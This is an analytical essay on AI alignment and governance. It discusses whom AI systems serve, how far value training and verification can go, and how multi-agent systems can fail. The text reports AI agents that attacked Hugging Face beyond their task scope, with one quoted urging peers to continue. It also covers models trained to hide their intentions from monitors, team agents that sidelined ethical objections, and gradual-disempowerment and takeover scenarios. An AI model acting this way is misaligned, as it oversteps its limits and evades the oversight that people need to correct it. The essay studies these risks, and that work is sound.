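OpenAI ranks instructions in what it calls a chain of command. The December 2025 version of its Model Spec puts OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from "developers" (the businesses that Anthropic calls operators), then those from users. By default, a web page or email that a model reads has no authority over it, so outsiders can't give it orders that way. OpenAI protects outsiders mainly by limiting what a model may do, such as through rules about violence and privacy. It also tells its models not to act directly to benefit humanity unless someone asks them to.

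Neither company's ranking clearly settles the loan case. Both usually put the bank's instructions above the applicant's, and the assistant tells no lies. An applicant could argue that charging people extra for not knowing the market turns Claude against its users. The bank could answer that shops do the same when they rely on customers not to compare prices. Claude would have to judge who was right, which is the kind of interpretation Razeghi describes.

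Each document gives the highest rank to the company that wrote it. Anthropic names Amanda Askell, a philosopher on its staff, as the main author of its constitution, and also took comments from outside experts and Claude models. OpenAI's staff write the Model Spec, although the company changed parts of it in 2025 after a public survey. A reasonable defence of the ranking is that a developer needs to be able to correct a model whose training has gone wrong. People behind a veil of ignorance might well give somebody that power if they care about safety and human control as much as Gabriel expects, but they would have less reason to let the same party write all the rules.

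Publishing Claude's constitution with reasons is a step towards public justification, because people can object to particular passages. Anthropic also asks Claude to favour conduct that a wide range of people could reasonably accept, and mentions the veil of ignorance as a guide, but outsiders had no vote on the constitution itself. A borrower who rejects it can complain to Anthropic or look for another lender, but she can't make Anthropic change it.

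### Whether a fair process only moves the problem

Großmann objects that this approach replaces the problem of finding the right values with that of defining a fair process. In the case of the 100 borrowers, a vote could keep the present prices, while a choice behind the veil could replace them with a single price. Existing human rights would probably allow either. Someone has to choose among these methods, and may pick one for the result they expect. Gabriel sees a risk of regress, because people who vote on principles must first decide how to vote and who may take part.

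The best reply is that people who disagree about results can often agree about procedures. Two children who both want the bigger piece of cake may accept that one of them cuts and the other chooses. A process can also be clearly unfair even when nobody knows which process is fairest. If the bank set the rule without considering the 30 borrowers, its process would be unfair by any of Gabriel's three methods.

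Gabriel also proposes tests for comparing processes. A good process gives nobody an arbitrary advantage, produces detailed guidance, and includes everyone willing to cooperate. It also allows for the possibility that most people are morally mistaken, as they often have been. By these tests, a vote that lets 70 people keep a discount at the expense of 30 looks poor. A firm believer in majority rule would disagree, and the argument would again be about values, so Großmann is right that no process can replace moral judgement. But the borrowers would be arguing about how far to protect a minority from a majority, which is a narrower question than what a good life requires.

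### What an agreement leaves in place

LaCroix accepts that fair procedures can reduce conflict over who has authority, but he does not think they fix faulty proxies or secrecy. Even if a citizens' assembly had written the rules for OpenAI's agents, training that rewarded them for getting round tasks could still have produced agents that attacked Hugging Face. LaCroix also doubts that any real process could be fully legitimate, because people with more power, expertise and information inevitably have more influence.

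A defender can reply that those agents would have broken the assembly's rules, so they would be misaligned on the fair-process view too. The view specifies a target, and engineers still have to build systems that meet it. LaCroix's point about proxies is a good argument that agreeing on principles isn't enough to align a system, but it doesn't refute the definition.

Secrecy is harder to deal with because it can make the process itself unfair. Suppose the bank invites borrowers to help write the assistant's rules, and everyone agrees that it should "offer each applicant a suitable loan". Only the bank knows that the assistant can predict which applicants will compare prices. If the borrowers knew this, they would probably demand a rule against using that prediction. The bank therefore has an advantage that the borrowers can't see, even though everyone has a vote.

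The obvious remedy is to make the bank disclose such facts beforehand and explain its decisions afterwards. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, find it more promising to make AI accountable to the people it makes decisions about than to involve the public in training it. They observe that people have good reason to accept many decisions by unelected officials, such as those in public health, because democratic institutions oversee these officials indirectly and the officials can give reasons that others can contest. An overcharged borrower could likewise demand the bank's reasons and challenge them, but only if a regulator or court could make the bank answer.

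## Can the technical task be separated from the choice of whom to serve?

Banks, borrowers and regulators could take years to agree on rules for loan assistants. Engineers may feel that they don't have to wait, because they can work out how to make an assistant follow rules now and give it the agreed rules later. The argument has three steps:

1. The methods for steering an AI system work for any target.
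2. A failure to steer is bad whatever the target is.
3. So researchers can solve steering first, and society can choose the target later.

If the technical task can be separated from the choice of whom to serve, the system-property view and the governance view hardly conflict, since one describes a job for engineers and the other a job for politics. If it can't, engineers may already be influencing the political choice when they pick a training method.

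Anthropic's early work followed roughly this order. According to the forum post *How to specify an alignment target*, the company wanted a helpful and harmless assistant but did not write down what those words meant. OpenAI now writes its target down in the Model Spec. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the document as something the public can inspect and debate, and does not claim that OpenAI's models already follow it perfectly.

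Developers can't train a model without a target. Anthropic's crowd workers rated answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and their ratings in effect became the target. *How to specify an alignment target* explains that the models trained to predict these ratings had first learned from preferences on sites such as Stack Exchange and Reddit. These people's preferences therefore shaped the assistant before anyone had decided whose preferences should. This does little harm in a laboratory if the developer can easily replace the provisional target afterwards.

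### Six problems with one name

Grietzer (2024), in an essay for the AI Objectives Institute, a group that wants AI to support human autonomy and flourishing, denies that there is a single alignment problem to solve first. The essay lists six problems that people call by that name:

- preventing AI agents from developing aims of their own and taking over
- making AI systems' reasoning intelligible to people
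- making AI good at solving problems as its users or designers specify them
- ensuring that AI strengthens people's ability to direct their own lives
- teaching advanced AI agents a human utility function, which is a mathematical ranking of outcomes by how much people value them
- ensuring that AI leads to good outcomes for society in the long term

The bank's loan assistant succeeds on the third problem but arguably fails on the last. Grietzer argues that treating any one of the six problems as the core of AI safety assumes a controversial theory about how it relates to the others.

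The essay's main example is what Grietzer calls the Berkeley Model, after a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. In this model, advanced AI agents either have a human utility function or want to take over, so teaching them human values is practically all that matters. Grietzer doubts this because people can be considerate to their friends without knowing everything their friends care about, and a system could understand human values well without caring about them.

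Grietzer also accuses the Berkeley Model of "content indifference", the assumption that aligning an AI to values is fully separate from choosing them. Grietzer grants that researchers might find a generic method, such as reading people's goals from their brains, but considers it just as plausible that a value which is hard to instil with one method is easy with another. For instance, a bank could easily give an AI a written list of permitted interest rates, but it would probably do better to teach the AI tact by example.

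### Whether some values are easier to instil

The essay reports no experiments, but researchers have since run several that bear on this charge. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained eight language models to express 15 values, one at a time. For each value, they collected pairs of answers, only one of which expressed it, and trained the model to prefer that answer. They then instructed the trained models to express the value while writing on 212 political topics, and counted how often the value appeared. The table gives some results at a standard training setting, averaged over all eight models.

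| Value | Training pairs | Texts expressing the value |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 66,509 | 71% |
| Justice | 3,590 | 50% |
| Fairness | 12,418 | 47% |
| Curiosity | 15,758 | 14% |
| Engagement | 8,899 | 2% |

The choice of topics might explain the difference between justice and curiosity, since an essay on fascism gives a writer more chances to mention justice than to show curiosity. The amount of training data can't explain it. The training settings also mattered, as open-mindedness rose from 17 to 55 per cent when Arora and colleagues let training move the models further from their starting point.

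Earlier training could also make it harder to give a model new values. Arora and colleagues included deception among the values they studied to see how it affected safety. After being trained for deception, models without previous instruction training expressed it more than any other value. In models that had already been trained as assistants, deception didn't reach the top five, and transparency came first. Most people will welcome this result, but it suggests that a developer who wants to change a model's values may have to overcome the ones it already has.

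Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, found more support for a generic method. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained four models on them separately. Training on a value consistently moved the models towards it. However, they started with 211 principles and kept only those they could test in a single exchange and whose opposite a model would produce, so they may have left out the hardest ones.

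They also had to drop 17 of the 66 values when they trained on existing collections of human preferences, because too few examples involved those values. With examples written by an AI model, they could train on all 66. As Grietzer expected, one method could therefore be used for some values that the other could not, but only because nobody had collected enough data.

Since real targets combine many values, Liu and colleagues also trained a model on 64 sets of six values. They estimated how well each set fitted together by comparing the model's internal activity patterns for each value. They then inserted a contrary answer into the conversation, as if the model had given it, and tested whether the model still kept to its values. Models with better-matched sets did so more often. The correlation was a moderate 0.43, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and it comes from a single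 fairly small model. If the result holds more widely, a committee that adds a value to a specification may make the model less likely to keep to the others.

In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote four constitutions for a small model, each based on a different moral outlook: good consequences, moral duty, virtue, and subordination to humanity. When the training examples covered every type of harm in the test, the virtue constitution produced the safest model and the subordination constitution the least safe. When the examples covered only harassment, the constitution based on consequences produced the safest model overall. A developer looking for the safest constitution would therefore have chosen differently depending on which training examples were used.

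The subordinate outlook also carried over least well to questions about the model's own moral beliefs, partly because the model hedged so much. This fits poorly with the expectation that obedience is the easiest thing to teach. But all four constitutions had a considerable effect. The original model gave harmful answers more than 90 per cent of the time, and even the worst of the narrowly trained models lowered that rate by about 56 percentage points.

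Other experiments suggest that models are very easy to steer. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026), an explicit instruction made the requested value the most prominent in all 20 combinations of model and value, even for values such as power and hedonism that models initially ranked low. In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu (2026) adjusted a model's internal activity and shifted its choices in the intended direction for all eight pairs of values they tested. By contrast, the models in *VALUEFLOW* (2026) barely moved away from benevolence even when prompted to reject it strongly.

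Some apparent differences between values may be due to chance. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) reports 500 attempts to steer models towards or away from honesty. The random seed mostly determined which direction was easier, and the answer was consistent for only 8 per cent of questions. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) compared ways of training models on one constitution. Two models trained on it from the start agreed with its priorities 75 and 65 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 32 per cent for the others. But with only 16 values to rank, none of these results differed significantly from chance.

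On this evidence, current methods can move a model at least partway towards most of the values researchers have tried. But they work better and more durably for some values than for others, and anyone who wants to leave the choice of values until later would need methods that work equally well and durably for all of them.

Developers may already choose targets partly by what they can train. Forethought's *What should go in a model spec?* lists trainability among four kinds of reason for including a quality, along with usefulness, accountability and helping society agree on standards. It suggests that honesty and courage may generalise better than unflinching obedience to rules, because training data describes many good people who had those virtues. It also warns that some qualities are hard to switch off, so a model trained to promote the public good might show that aim when a user needs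 a neutral mediator. A borrowers' council that wanted both public-spiritedness and neutrality would need to know whether engineers could deliver them in one model.

### Whether every failure is bad

A failure to steer an AI system can sometimes do good, as when a loan assistant disobeys the bank and charges borrowers less. Even when a very powerful system develops aims that nobody chose, how bad the failure is can depend on what the system was meant to do.

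Forethought's *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?* argues that a developer's specification may matter even if the model doesn't fully follow it, because the model may still end up with some of the intended values. For instance, people may find it easier to make deals with a risk-averse, cooperative model. A developer who expected to fail would therefore have reason to choose the target carefully before solving the steering problem. The resulting advice is fairly similar to the advice for a model certain to be aligned, so this consideration may change few decisions.

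Ball and Hackemann, whom Großmann cites, argue that alignment methods can also be used for censorship and manipulation. If these methods work for any target, they work for a censor's target too. People who fear an AI system's operator more than the system itself may even hope that the methods fail. The more firmly someone believes that the methods work for any target, the more reason they have to ask beforehand who will be allowed to use them.

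### Work that helps one aim and hurts another

Jha and colleagues argue that there is no single technical task to put first. In a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, they distinguish three senses of alignment: task reliability, social judiciousness (not worsening harmful social trends) and takeover avoidance. These ideals differ both in what people want to align and in what they want to align it with.

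Work on one ideal can set back another. To reduce sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear, developers could give the model better access to facts or train it to refuse to help a user develop a pseudoscientific theory. This might keep people from retreating into flattering falsehoods. But better access to facts could also help a model with dangerous aims understand its situation, and people who worry about concentrated power may not want a company's model to overrule its users.

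Jha and colleagues also cite evidence that training a model to write inoffensive reasoning may teach it to hide its intentions. Its written reasoning would then look better to users, but people watching for a takeover would lose a warning sign. In another of their examples, a developer trains a model to do better at mathematics and finds that it also makes more false statements. They note that this happened with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which made such errors more often than GPT-4.5.

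They acknowledge that some work serves several ideals. Filtering harmful material out of training data may make models both fairer and less dangerous without making them much less useful, and independent testing may help too. But an auditor has to know what to test for, and a check for demographic bias doesn't test whether a model can copy itself to another computer.

The paper goes too far when it concludes that no single ideal could unite the three because some work helps one and hurts another. Someone who wants a car to be both safe and cheap can trade one against the other and still have a single idea of a good car. Jha and colleagues also don't show how common the conflicts are. They leave to future research how often reducing false statements also improves a model's ability to scheme.

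The paper's examples are mostly about which dangers to worry about, not whom a system should serve. The bank and a borrowers' council might agree on whether to reduce false statements. The paper is therefore good evidence that "steering" covers several jobs that can conflict, but weaker evidence that those jobs depend on the choice of principal. It also isn't independent confirmation of Grietzer's essay, because Jha's internal writings inspired that essay.

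### Targets that keep moving

Großmann argues that human values don't provide a unique and stable target. Someone has to decide what the target ought to be, find out what people want and what will bring it about, and keep up as all of this changes.

Even a narrow technical job can involve the first of these decisions. To remove gender bias from a program's representation of words, researchers broke the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". They had to judge which link was a stereotype and which was part of the word's meaning.

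Facts can be as uncertain as values. In another of Großmann's examples, an AI system helps a drug company improve the way a protein binds to its target. This looks harmless until a new disease appears that depends on almost the same binding. The knowledge could then also help someone make a weapon. Whether people would want the system to help depends on facts that perhaps nobody knows yet.

Großmann calls the effect of AI on people's values "performative target shift". Widespread use of AI might, for instance, make people more willing to accept machines that act on their own. Similarly, if every bank's assistant charged more to people who didn't know the market, borrowers might come to see this as normal. A later survey would then show that the assistants were well aligned with public opinion, even though they had helped to form it.

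This is a serious problem for choosing the target later, because the people who choose will already have lived with AI systems built to somebody's provisional target. Grietzer makes the related point that early AI may change the economic and ideological conditions in which people develop later systems.

Changes in what society wants are not in themselves an argument against solving steering first. The forum post *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* compares alignment to raising children, a task no parent ever finishes. But parents who have learned to explain rules clearly can use that skill again when the rules change. Similarly, a reusable steering method would be more useful the more often society changes its mind.

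*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) suggests that a constitution that relies more on judgement than on rules should, in principle, cope better with change. If developers do have to retrain a model, though, its earlier training may affect how easily its preferences change. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compared models that had reached similar preferences by different routes. How well those preferences withstood further training depended on whether later training stages had changed the preferences formed in the first.

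### What no general method can certify

Großmann's second claim is that, even with a fixed target, no general method can guarantee that a complex AI system will meet it in every situation. Part of the argument rests on proofs from computer science, including proofs that some problems are undecidable, meaning that no program can answer them correctly in every case.

The standard argument for such a result starts by supposing that we have a perfect checker, which can tell whether any given program would ever leak a customer's data. For any harmless program P, we could write a new program that runs P and leaks the data if P ever finishes. We could then use the checker on the new program to find out whether P ever finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine this for all programs, so the perfect checker can't exist.

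Other problems are decidable but may take far too long to solve. Großmann cites a proof by Agarwal (2026) that checking a non-trivial alignment property on every possible input is NP-hard for feed-forward networks, a simple type of neural network. Every known method for solving NP-hard problems can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Suppose a network receives 100 yes-or-no facts about a loan applicant. These facts can combine in 2^100 ways, and a computer that checked a billion combinations per second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all. Some methods can often skip most of the combinations, but no known method can do so for every network.

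Agarwal also shows that a finite number of observations can't generally certify a system's behaviour over unlimited possible inputs, so testing a sample doesn't remove the difficulty. Großmann cites a proof that no monitor watching a sufficiently powerful system while it runs can always determine in advance whether an action will cause harm.

These worst-case results rule out a method that works for every system and every property, but not a proof about a particular system. The bank could let a language model talk to applicants while a short conventional program looked up the interest rate in a published table. An auditor could then check every entry in the table and prove that nobody would be charged a different rate. The proof wouldn't cover what the language model said, so the model might still persuade a hurried applicant to borrow too much.

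Großmann accepts that narrow, well-defined goals are achievable under restricted conditions. He also discusses Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal that combines a formal specification, a model of the world and a program that checks the system against both. Such a guarantee is only as good as the specification and the model. An assistant verified to cause no "financial hardship" would give borrowers little protection if the specification left out their existing debts.

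Großmann agrees that approximate alignment may be good enough for many uses, since people rarely demand proof from other technologies, but points out that rare failures add up. An assistant that fails once in 100,000 conversations and holds five million a day will fail about 50 times a day. If it can copy itself or influence other systems, one failure may also spread.

Whether the separability argument holds depends on what counts as solving steering. If solving it requires a guarantee for every situation, a society that waits for a solution before choosing a target could wait forever. If it requires only that systems be reliable enough, someone has to decide which failures matter and how many are acceptable, and people harmed by the failures may decide differently from people who profit from the system.

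The proofs partly support content indifference, because they apply to every non-trivial property, whatever values it reflects. But some targets are easier to check than others. An auditor can verify that an assistant quotes only the rates in a table more definitively than that it treats every applicant fairly. The choice of target therefore affects how much assurance is possible, and a regulator might reasonably prefer a cruder rule that it can enforce.

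### What governance needs from engineers

The choice of whom an AI serves also depends on the technical task of making it controllable. Grietzer worries that markets will produce powerful AI systems that pursue profit at the public's expense, but concedes that this assumes the systems are at least minimally controllable. A company can't use AI for its own ends if the AI ignores it, and the town's charge on the freight company would fail for the same reason. Grietzer therefore expects the future of AI to depend on both technical safety work and institutional reform. The agents that broke into Hugging Face showed that developers can't take even minimal control for granted.

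Minimal control is much weaker than the guarantee that Großmann considers impossible. Suppose a law requires the bank to charge every borrower £290 in interest, and the assistant follows the new instruction in nine conversations out of ten. Of the 30 borrowers who used to pay £500, 27 now pay £290. Most of them benefit from the law even though the assistant is imperfect, and the bank can refund the other three if someone notices the mistake.

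Detecting a model's misbehaviour is also a technical problem. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* finds significant gaps in outsiders' evidence about whether models follow their developers' specifications. Users may not realise that a model has manipulated them, and a company in a hurry may run poor tests. A regulator that can't tell whether a bank's AI assistant obeys the law can't easily tell whether the bank does either. Better inspection methods would therefore strengthen institutions, whatever rules they adopted.

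Institutions can stop people from building or using AI systems even if no one can steer those systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as Großmann quotes it, wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved the alignment problem. This is the strictest form of the separability argument, and it depends on governance from the start, because governments would have to control companies and their computers for as long as the research took. Without some restraint like this, developers will keep releasing systems with provisional targets while they work on steering, and the public will get used to those targets before choosing its own.

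## Do well-behaved systems add up to good collective outcomes?

Even if developers learn to make every AI system do what its operator wants, people might still dislike the combined result of many such systems running side by side. This is partly a question of composition, or whether a property of each part carries over to the whole. If every part of a machine contains iron, so does the machine, but the machine can be too heavy to lift even if anyone could lift each part.

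### Ten farms and one aquifer

Ten farms draw water from the same underground source, and an AI agent controls each farm's pump. An extra unit of water earns a farm 3. It also lowers the water table, so each of the ten farms pays 0.5 more for pumping. The unit costs the group 5 in total, but the farm that takes it pays only 0.5 and comes out 2.5 ahead.

Each agent works out that its owner gains 2.5 by pumping, whatever the other nine do. All ten therefore pump, and every owner ends up with 3 − (10 × 0.5) = −2. If none had pumped, each would have ended up with 0.

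| Farms that pump extra | Result for each that pumps | Result for each that doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −6 |
| 9 | −1.5 | −4.5 | −18 |
| 10 | −2 | – | −20 |

Economists call this a tragedy of the commons. All ten agents are aligned by Christiano's definition. None could have done better for its owner by holding back alone, since that would have left the owner with −4.5. The operators here harm one another, whereas the freight company's lorries harmed residents who had no lorries.

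One could reply that a more skilful agent would have contacted the others and proposed a pact, since no owner wants to end up with −2. The pact wouldn't need every farm. If seven hold back while three pump, the seven get −1.5 each, which is still better than −2. But any of the seven could get 1 instead of −1.5 by breaking the pact, so they would need a way to check one another's pumps and punish cheating.

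### Teams that work for one client

The farms have competing interests, but agents that work for the same client can also behave worse together than alone. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with teams built from the same model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their main experiments used its model Claude Opus 4.1.

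Ten of the 12 tasks asked an AI consultancy for a business proposal. The researchers based these tasks on large enforcement actions by ten US federal agencies, so each client had a goal that a real company had allegedly pursued by unlawful means. In one task, a regional bank wanted to grow and raise its profit margins. Countrywide Financial, a real lender, faced a $335 million settlement for allegedly pursuing these goals through discriminatory lending. The consultancy's agents worked as managers, specialists and interns, and emailed one another. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers gave the single agent a list of the same roles and had it simulate a discussion among them before writing its proposal.

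An AI model graded each proposal from 1 to 7 for business value and for ethics. The business score came from a rubric for consulting competitions, with six criteria such as innovation and cost savings. The ethics score used eight criteria adapted from Claude's constitution, including dignity and non-discrimination.

The two software tasks needed no judge. In one, agents wrote a program to recommend 50 news articles, using data in which false stories tended to attract more views. The business score measured total views, and the ethics score depended on how much misinformation the program recommended. In the other, agents wrote a program to select which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one, and the scores depended on the average cost and the share of sepsis cases missed.

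On average, the teams did better at business and worse at ethics than the single agents. In the consultancy tasks, they scored 2.92 points lower on ethics. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points after Shen and colleagues removed all refusals. When asked how to make a social media company grow, for example, single agents averaged 6.53 for ethics and teams averaged 3.41.

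The AI judge might have been rewarding cautious wording, so the researchers also asked crowdworkers to rate 74 proposals by the consequences of carrying them out. The raters didn't know which system had written each proposal. On scores rescaled to 0–1, they gave single agents 0.72 and teams 0.38, while the judge gave them 0.85 and 0.42. The crowdworkers also rated single agents higher, but by a smaller margin, and their ratings correlated only moderately with the judge's (0.57).

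The transcripts suggest two causes. Managers split up the work, and agents with narrow jobs such as financial projections didn't consider ethics. Some agents with a broader view did raise concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored them and then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent did so, even though its own program was more balanced.

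Adding reviewers did not close the gap. Shen and colleagues also tried 90 versions of the consultancy, with three to 16 agents, but reorganising it made little difference. The choice of model mattered much more. The table shows how far teams fell behind single agents on ethics, scored from 0 to 1, for Opus 4.1 and its successor.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
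| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |

Sonnet 4, another Anthropic model, had gaps as large as Opus 4.1's. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, had no general gap, but this is weak evidence that teams of them are safe. GPT-4.1 already scored low on ethics when working alone, and GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format. When the researchers graded OpenAI's models by OpenAI's own Model Spec, teams did worse in only some scenarios, including the bank scenario, where the gap was 1.4 points.

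Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two kinds of work, that crowdworkers aren't experts in ethics, and that enforcement actions reflect politics as well as harm. They claim only that in some realistic cases a model follows its specification when working alone but not when working in a team. All five models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

In the experiment, adherence to the constitution failed to carry over from single agents to teams. The experiment doesn't show the same failure for intent alignment, since the clients asked for profit and the teams came closer to delivering it. Even on the constitution, Großmann cautions that nobody established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. An agent that stops emailing a colleague who raises ethical concerns has arguably misbehaved as an individual. This is close to Dai's difficulty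 about whether a system can be aligned apart from its situation, since the same model behaved well when it was given the whole problem and worse when it was given only a piece. Whether or not the individual agents were aligned, the clients couldn't have predicted the team's behaviour from tests of a single agent.

### Who speaks first

The order in which agents speak can also change what a group decides. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 5,760 invented credit applications. "Topology" here means which agents see one another's answers, in what order, and how the system combines them. Four copies of a model played a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. In one arrangement they took turns, each reading what the earlier ones had written, and the last made the decision. The researchers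 tried all 24 possible orders with the same agents, instructions and applications. In a second arrangement, the four agents judged each application separately and another agent combined their answers.

When the agents took turns, approval rates were lowest if the risk manager went first and highest if the data scientist did. The paper is inconsistent about the size of the effect. For small models, it gives a range from 67 to over 95 per cent in one place and a spread of 59 percentage points in another. For large models, it gives a spread of 14 points, then at least 21. Even 14 points would change the decision for about 800 of the 5,760 applicants.

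Agents built on small models agreed with one another about 90 per cent of the time and corrected about 20 per cent of errors. Agents built on large models agreed more than 99.9 per cent of the time and corrected almost none. Bajaj and colleagues infer that the later agents simply followed the first. High agreement alone wouldn't prove this, because capable agents might all have read the application correctly, but then their order shouldn't have affected the results as it did.

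Having the agents judge separately removed the effect of order, but with the smallest model the committee then approved about 98 per cent of applicants, including 95 per cent of those with poor credit. The lender learns almost nothing about who can repay from such decisions, even though they look fair if we only compare approval rates between ethnic groups. A larger model from the same family was better at telling applicants apart, approving 75 per cent of those with poor credit and 90 per cent of those with good credit.

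That comparison doesn't fit well with the rest of the paper's title, "Not on Model Scale or Alignment", because the same arrangement worked much better with a larger model. The experiment is good evidence for the more modest claim that a regulator who examined the four agents one at a time could not have told how many people the lender would turn down.

### When cooperation is the problem

Agents that work for different people also have to reach agreements. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an agent's alignment with other agents' objectives, with its own user's preferences, and with human values in general. These can conflict when agents try to agree. In the paper's example, agents for a humanitarian organisation, two governments and a logistics company arrange deliveries of medical aid after an earthquake. All four parties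 want the aid to arrive, but the organisation wants to send it where the need is greatest, each government wants to put its own citizens first, and the company wants to keep costs down. The agents might agree fastest by adopting the most powerful party's priorities, and villages that no powerful party cares about would then wait longest.

Carichon and colleagues report no experiments, but draw on social science to describe how human groups go wrong, for instance by trusting their most confident members or leaving responsibility to somebody else. They argue that AI agents may do the same. The comparison is uncertain because AI agents don't share all of people's motives. Still, the reviewers who approved bad software in the experiments by Shen and colleagues do seem to have left responsibility to others. Carichon and colleagues call for simulations to study such failures, and for rules that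 let people trace who is responsible for what a group of agents does.

They also cite an experiment in which AI pricing agents kept prices above the competitive level without any human arranging it. The farmers suffered because their agents didn't cooperate, whereas the pricing agents' cooperation lets their owners profit at the customers' expense. Whether cooperation among AI systems is good therefore depends on how it affects the people left out of it.

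Agents may also encourage one another to misbehave. Großmann quotes an agent from the Hugging Face attack, which noted that the attack was outside the scope of its task and then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". The agent was already willing to do something OpenAI didn't want, so this isn't a case of good parts forming a bad whole, but its peers seem to have made it more willing. Großmann also cites a study by De Marzo and colleagues in which every agent had a default opinion, and pressure to conform could push a whole population towards the opposite one.

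### A process without a culprit

The same concern applies to whole economies. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a 2021 post by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes processes that tend to continue no matter which agents carry out the steps. One example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and she catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still gets there. It might be easier to change the whole group's mind than to keep just one member away from the restaurant.

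In Critch's main story, companies buy software to automate management. The most automated companies make deals faster, so their competitors have to automate too. Automated mines, builders and factories begin to trade mostly with one another, and need people less and less. They sell goods so cheaply that harm is hard to prove in court. By the time people realise that the companies no longer serve them, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies eventually use up farmland, drinking water and other things that people need to survive.

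Critch then retells the story twice, once with engineers automated before managers and once with banks that automate to keep up. It ends the same way each time because companies face the same pressure to produce. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, explains that roles such as producer and consumer account for such an outcome better than the choices of particular firms do. Critch concludes that aligning or shutting down individual AI systems would not be enough. He recommends giving AI systems strong preferences against human extinction and reducing the competitive pressure on companies.

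Some alignment researchers replied that the story depends on ordinary misalignment. If an automated chief executive really served its shareholders, it would have no reason to value production for its own sake. It would warn the board about the danger, and if food or oxygen ran short, it would try hard to secure them for the shareholders. Looking after people would also cost an advanced economy very little, so a company that did so wouldn't have to fall far behind its competitors.

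Critch answered that the automated executive could be obedient throughout. At first it checks its decisions with the board, but the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to hold fewer. It warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board would like all the companies to slow down, but a company that did so alone would lose ground to the others. Whatever the other boards do, each one gains by giving up some supervision, just as each farm gained by pumping.

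Both sides therefore think the companies need an agreement, but they disagree about how much AI would help them reach one. One critic suggested that aligned systems could work out how to cooperate. Critch thought that bargaining between AI-run companies needed separate research. His account of how boards might gradually give up supervision is plausible, but the later part is harder to believe, because a disaster that unfolds over years gives obedient systems many chances to report it and their owners many chances to react.

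### Gradual disempowerment

Companies have competed for centuries without making people unnecessary. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because they couldn't function without them. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of output, so companies need people as both workers and customers. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives them a reason to educate people and keep them reasonably content. Voting and consumer choice also matter, but Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate the importance of being needed because we have always been needed.

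If AI does most jobs better and more cheaply, companies and states will need people less. Companies that insist on human supervision will lose business to those that don't, and countries will fear falling behind their rivals. Nobody has to plan this, unlike an AI-enabled coup. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, whose governments can be less attentive to their citizens. They call it relative disempowerment if people stay rich but lose their influence, and absolute disempowerment if people can't even afford basic resources such as land and energy.

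A government may not be able to correct an unhealthy economy. If it taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes, and they would lose one source of power over it. Companies can also use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent this outcome, and that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for doing so.

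In an interview with David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, Rob Wiblin objected that if people owned all the AI systems, they would receive the profits and wouldn't lose income. This is a good reply to the claim that automation must make people poor, at least for shareholders. But ownership has value only while states enforce it, and the paper doubts that states would keep serving people they no longer needed.

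*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to the paper, guesses that such scenarios are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. It also argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, since people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. A patient who follows a good doctor's advice hasn't lost control of her health if she can change doctors, so the paper has to show that people couldn't take back the decisions they had handed to AI. It argues that taking them back would be hard because people would have lost economic and political influence at the same time.

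The argument also assumes that AI keeps improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds the same assumption of uninterrupted progress in other gradual scenarios. People who notice they are losing influence might strike or vote to slow AI development while they still have some power. Fear of falling behind other countries might discourage them, but it might also lead governments to negotiate.

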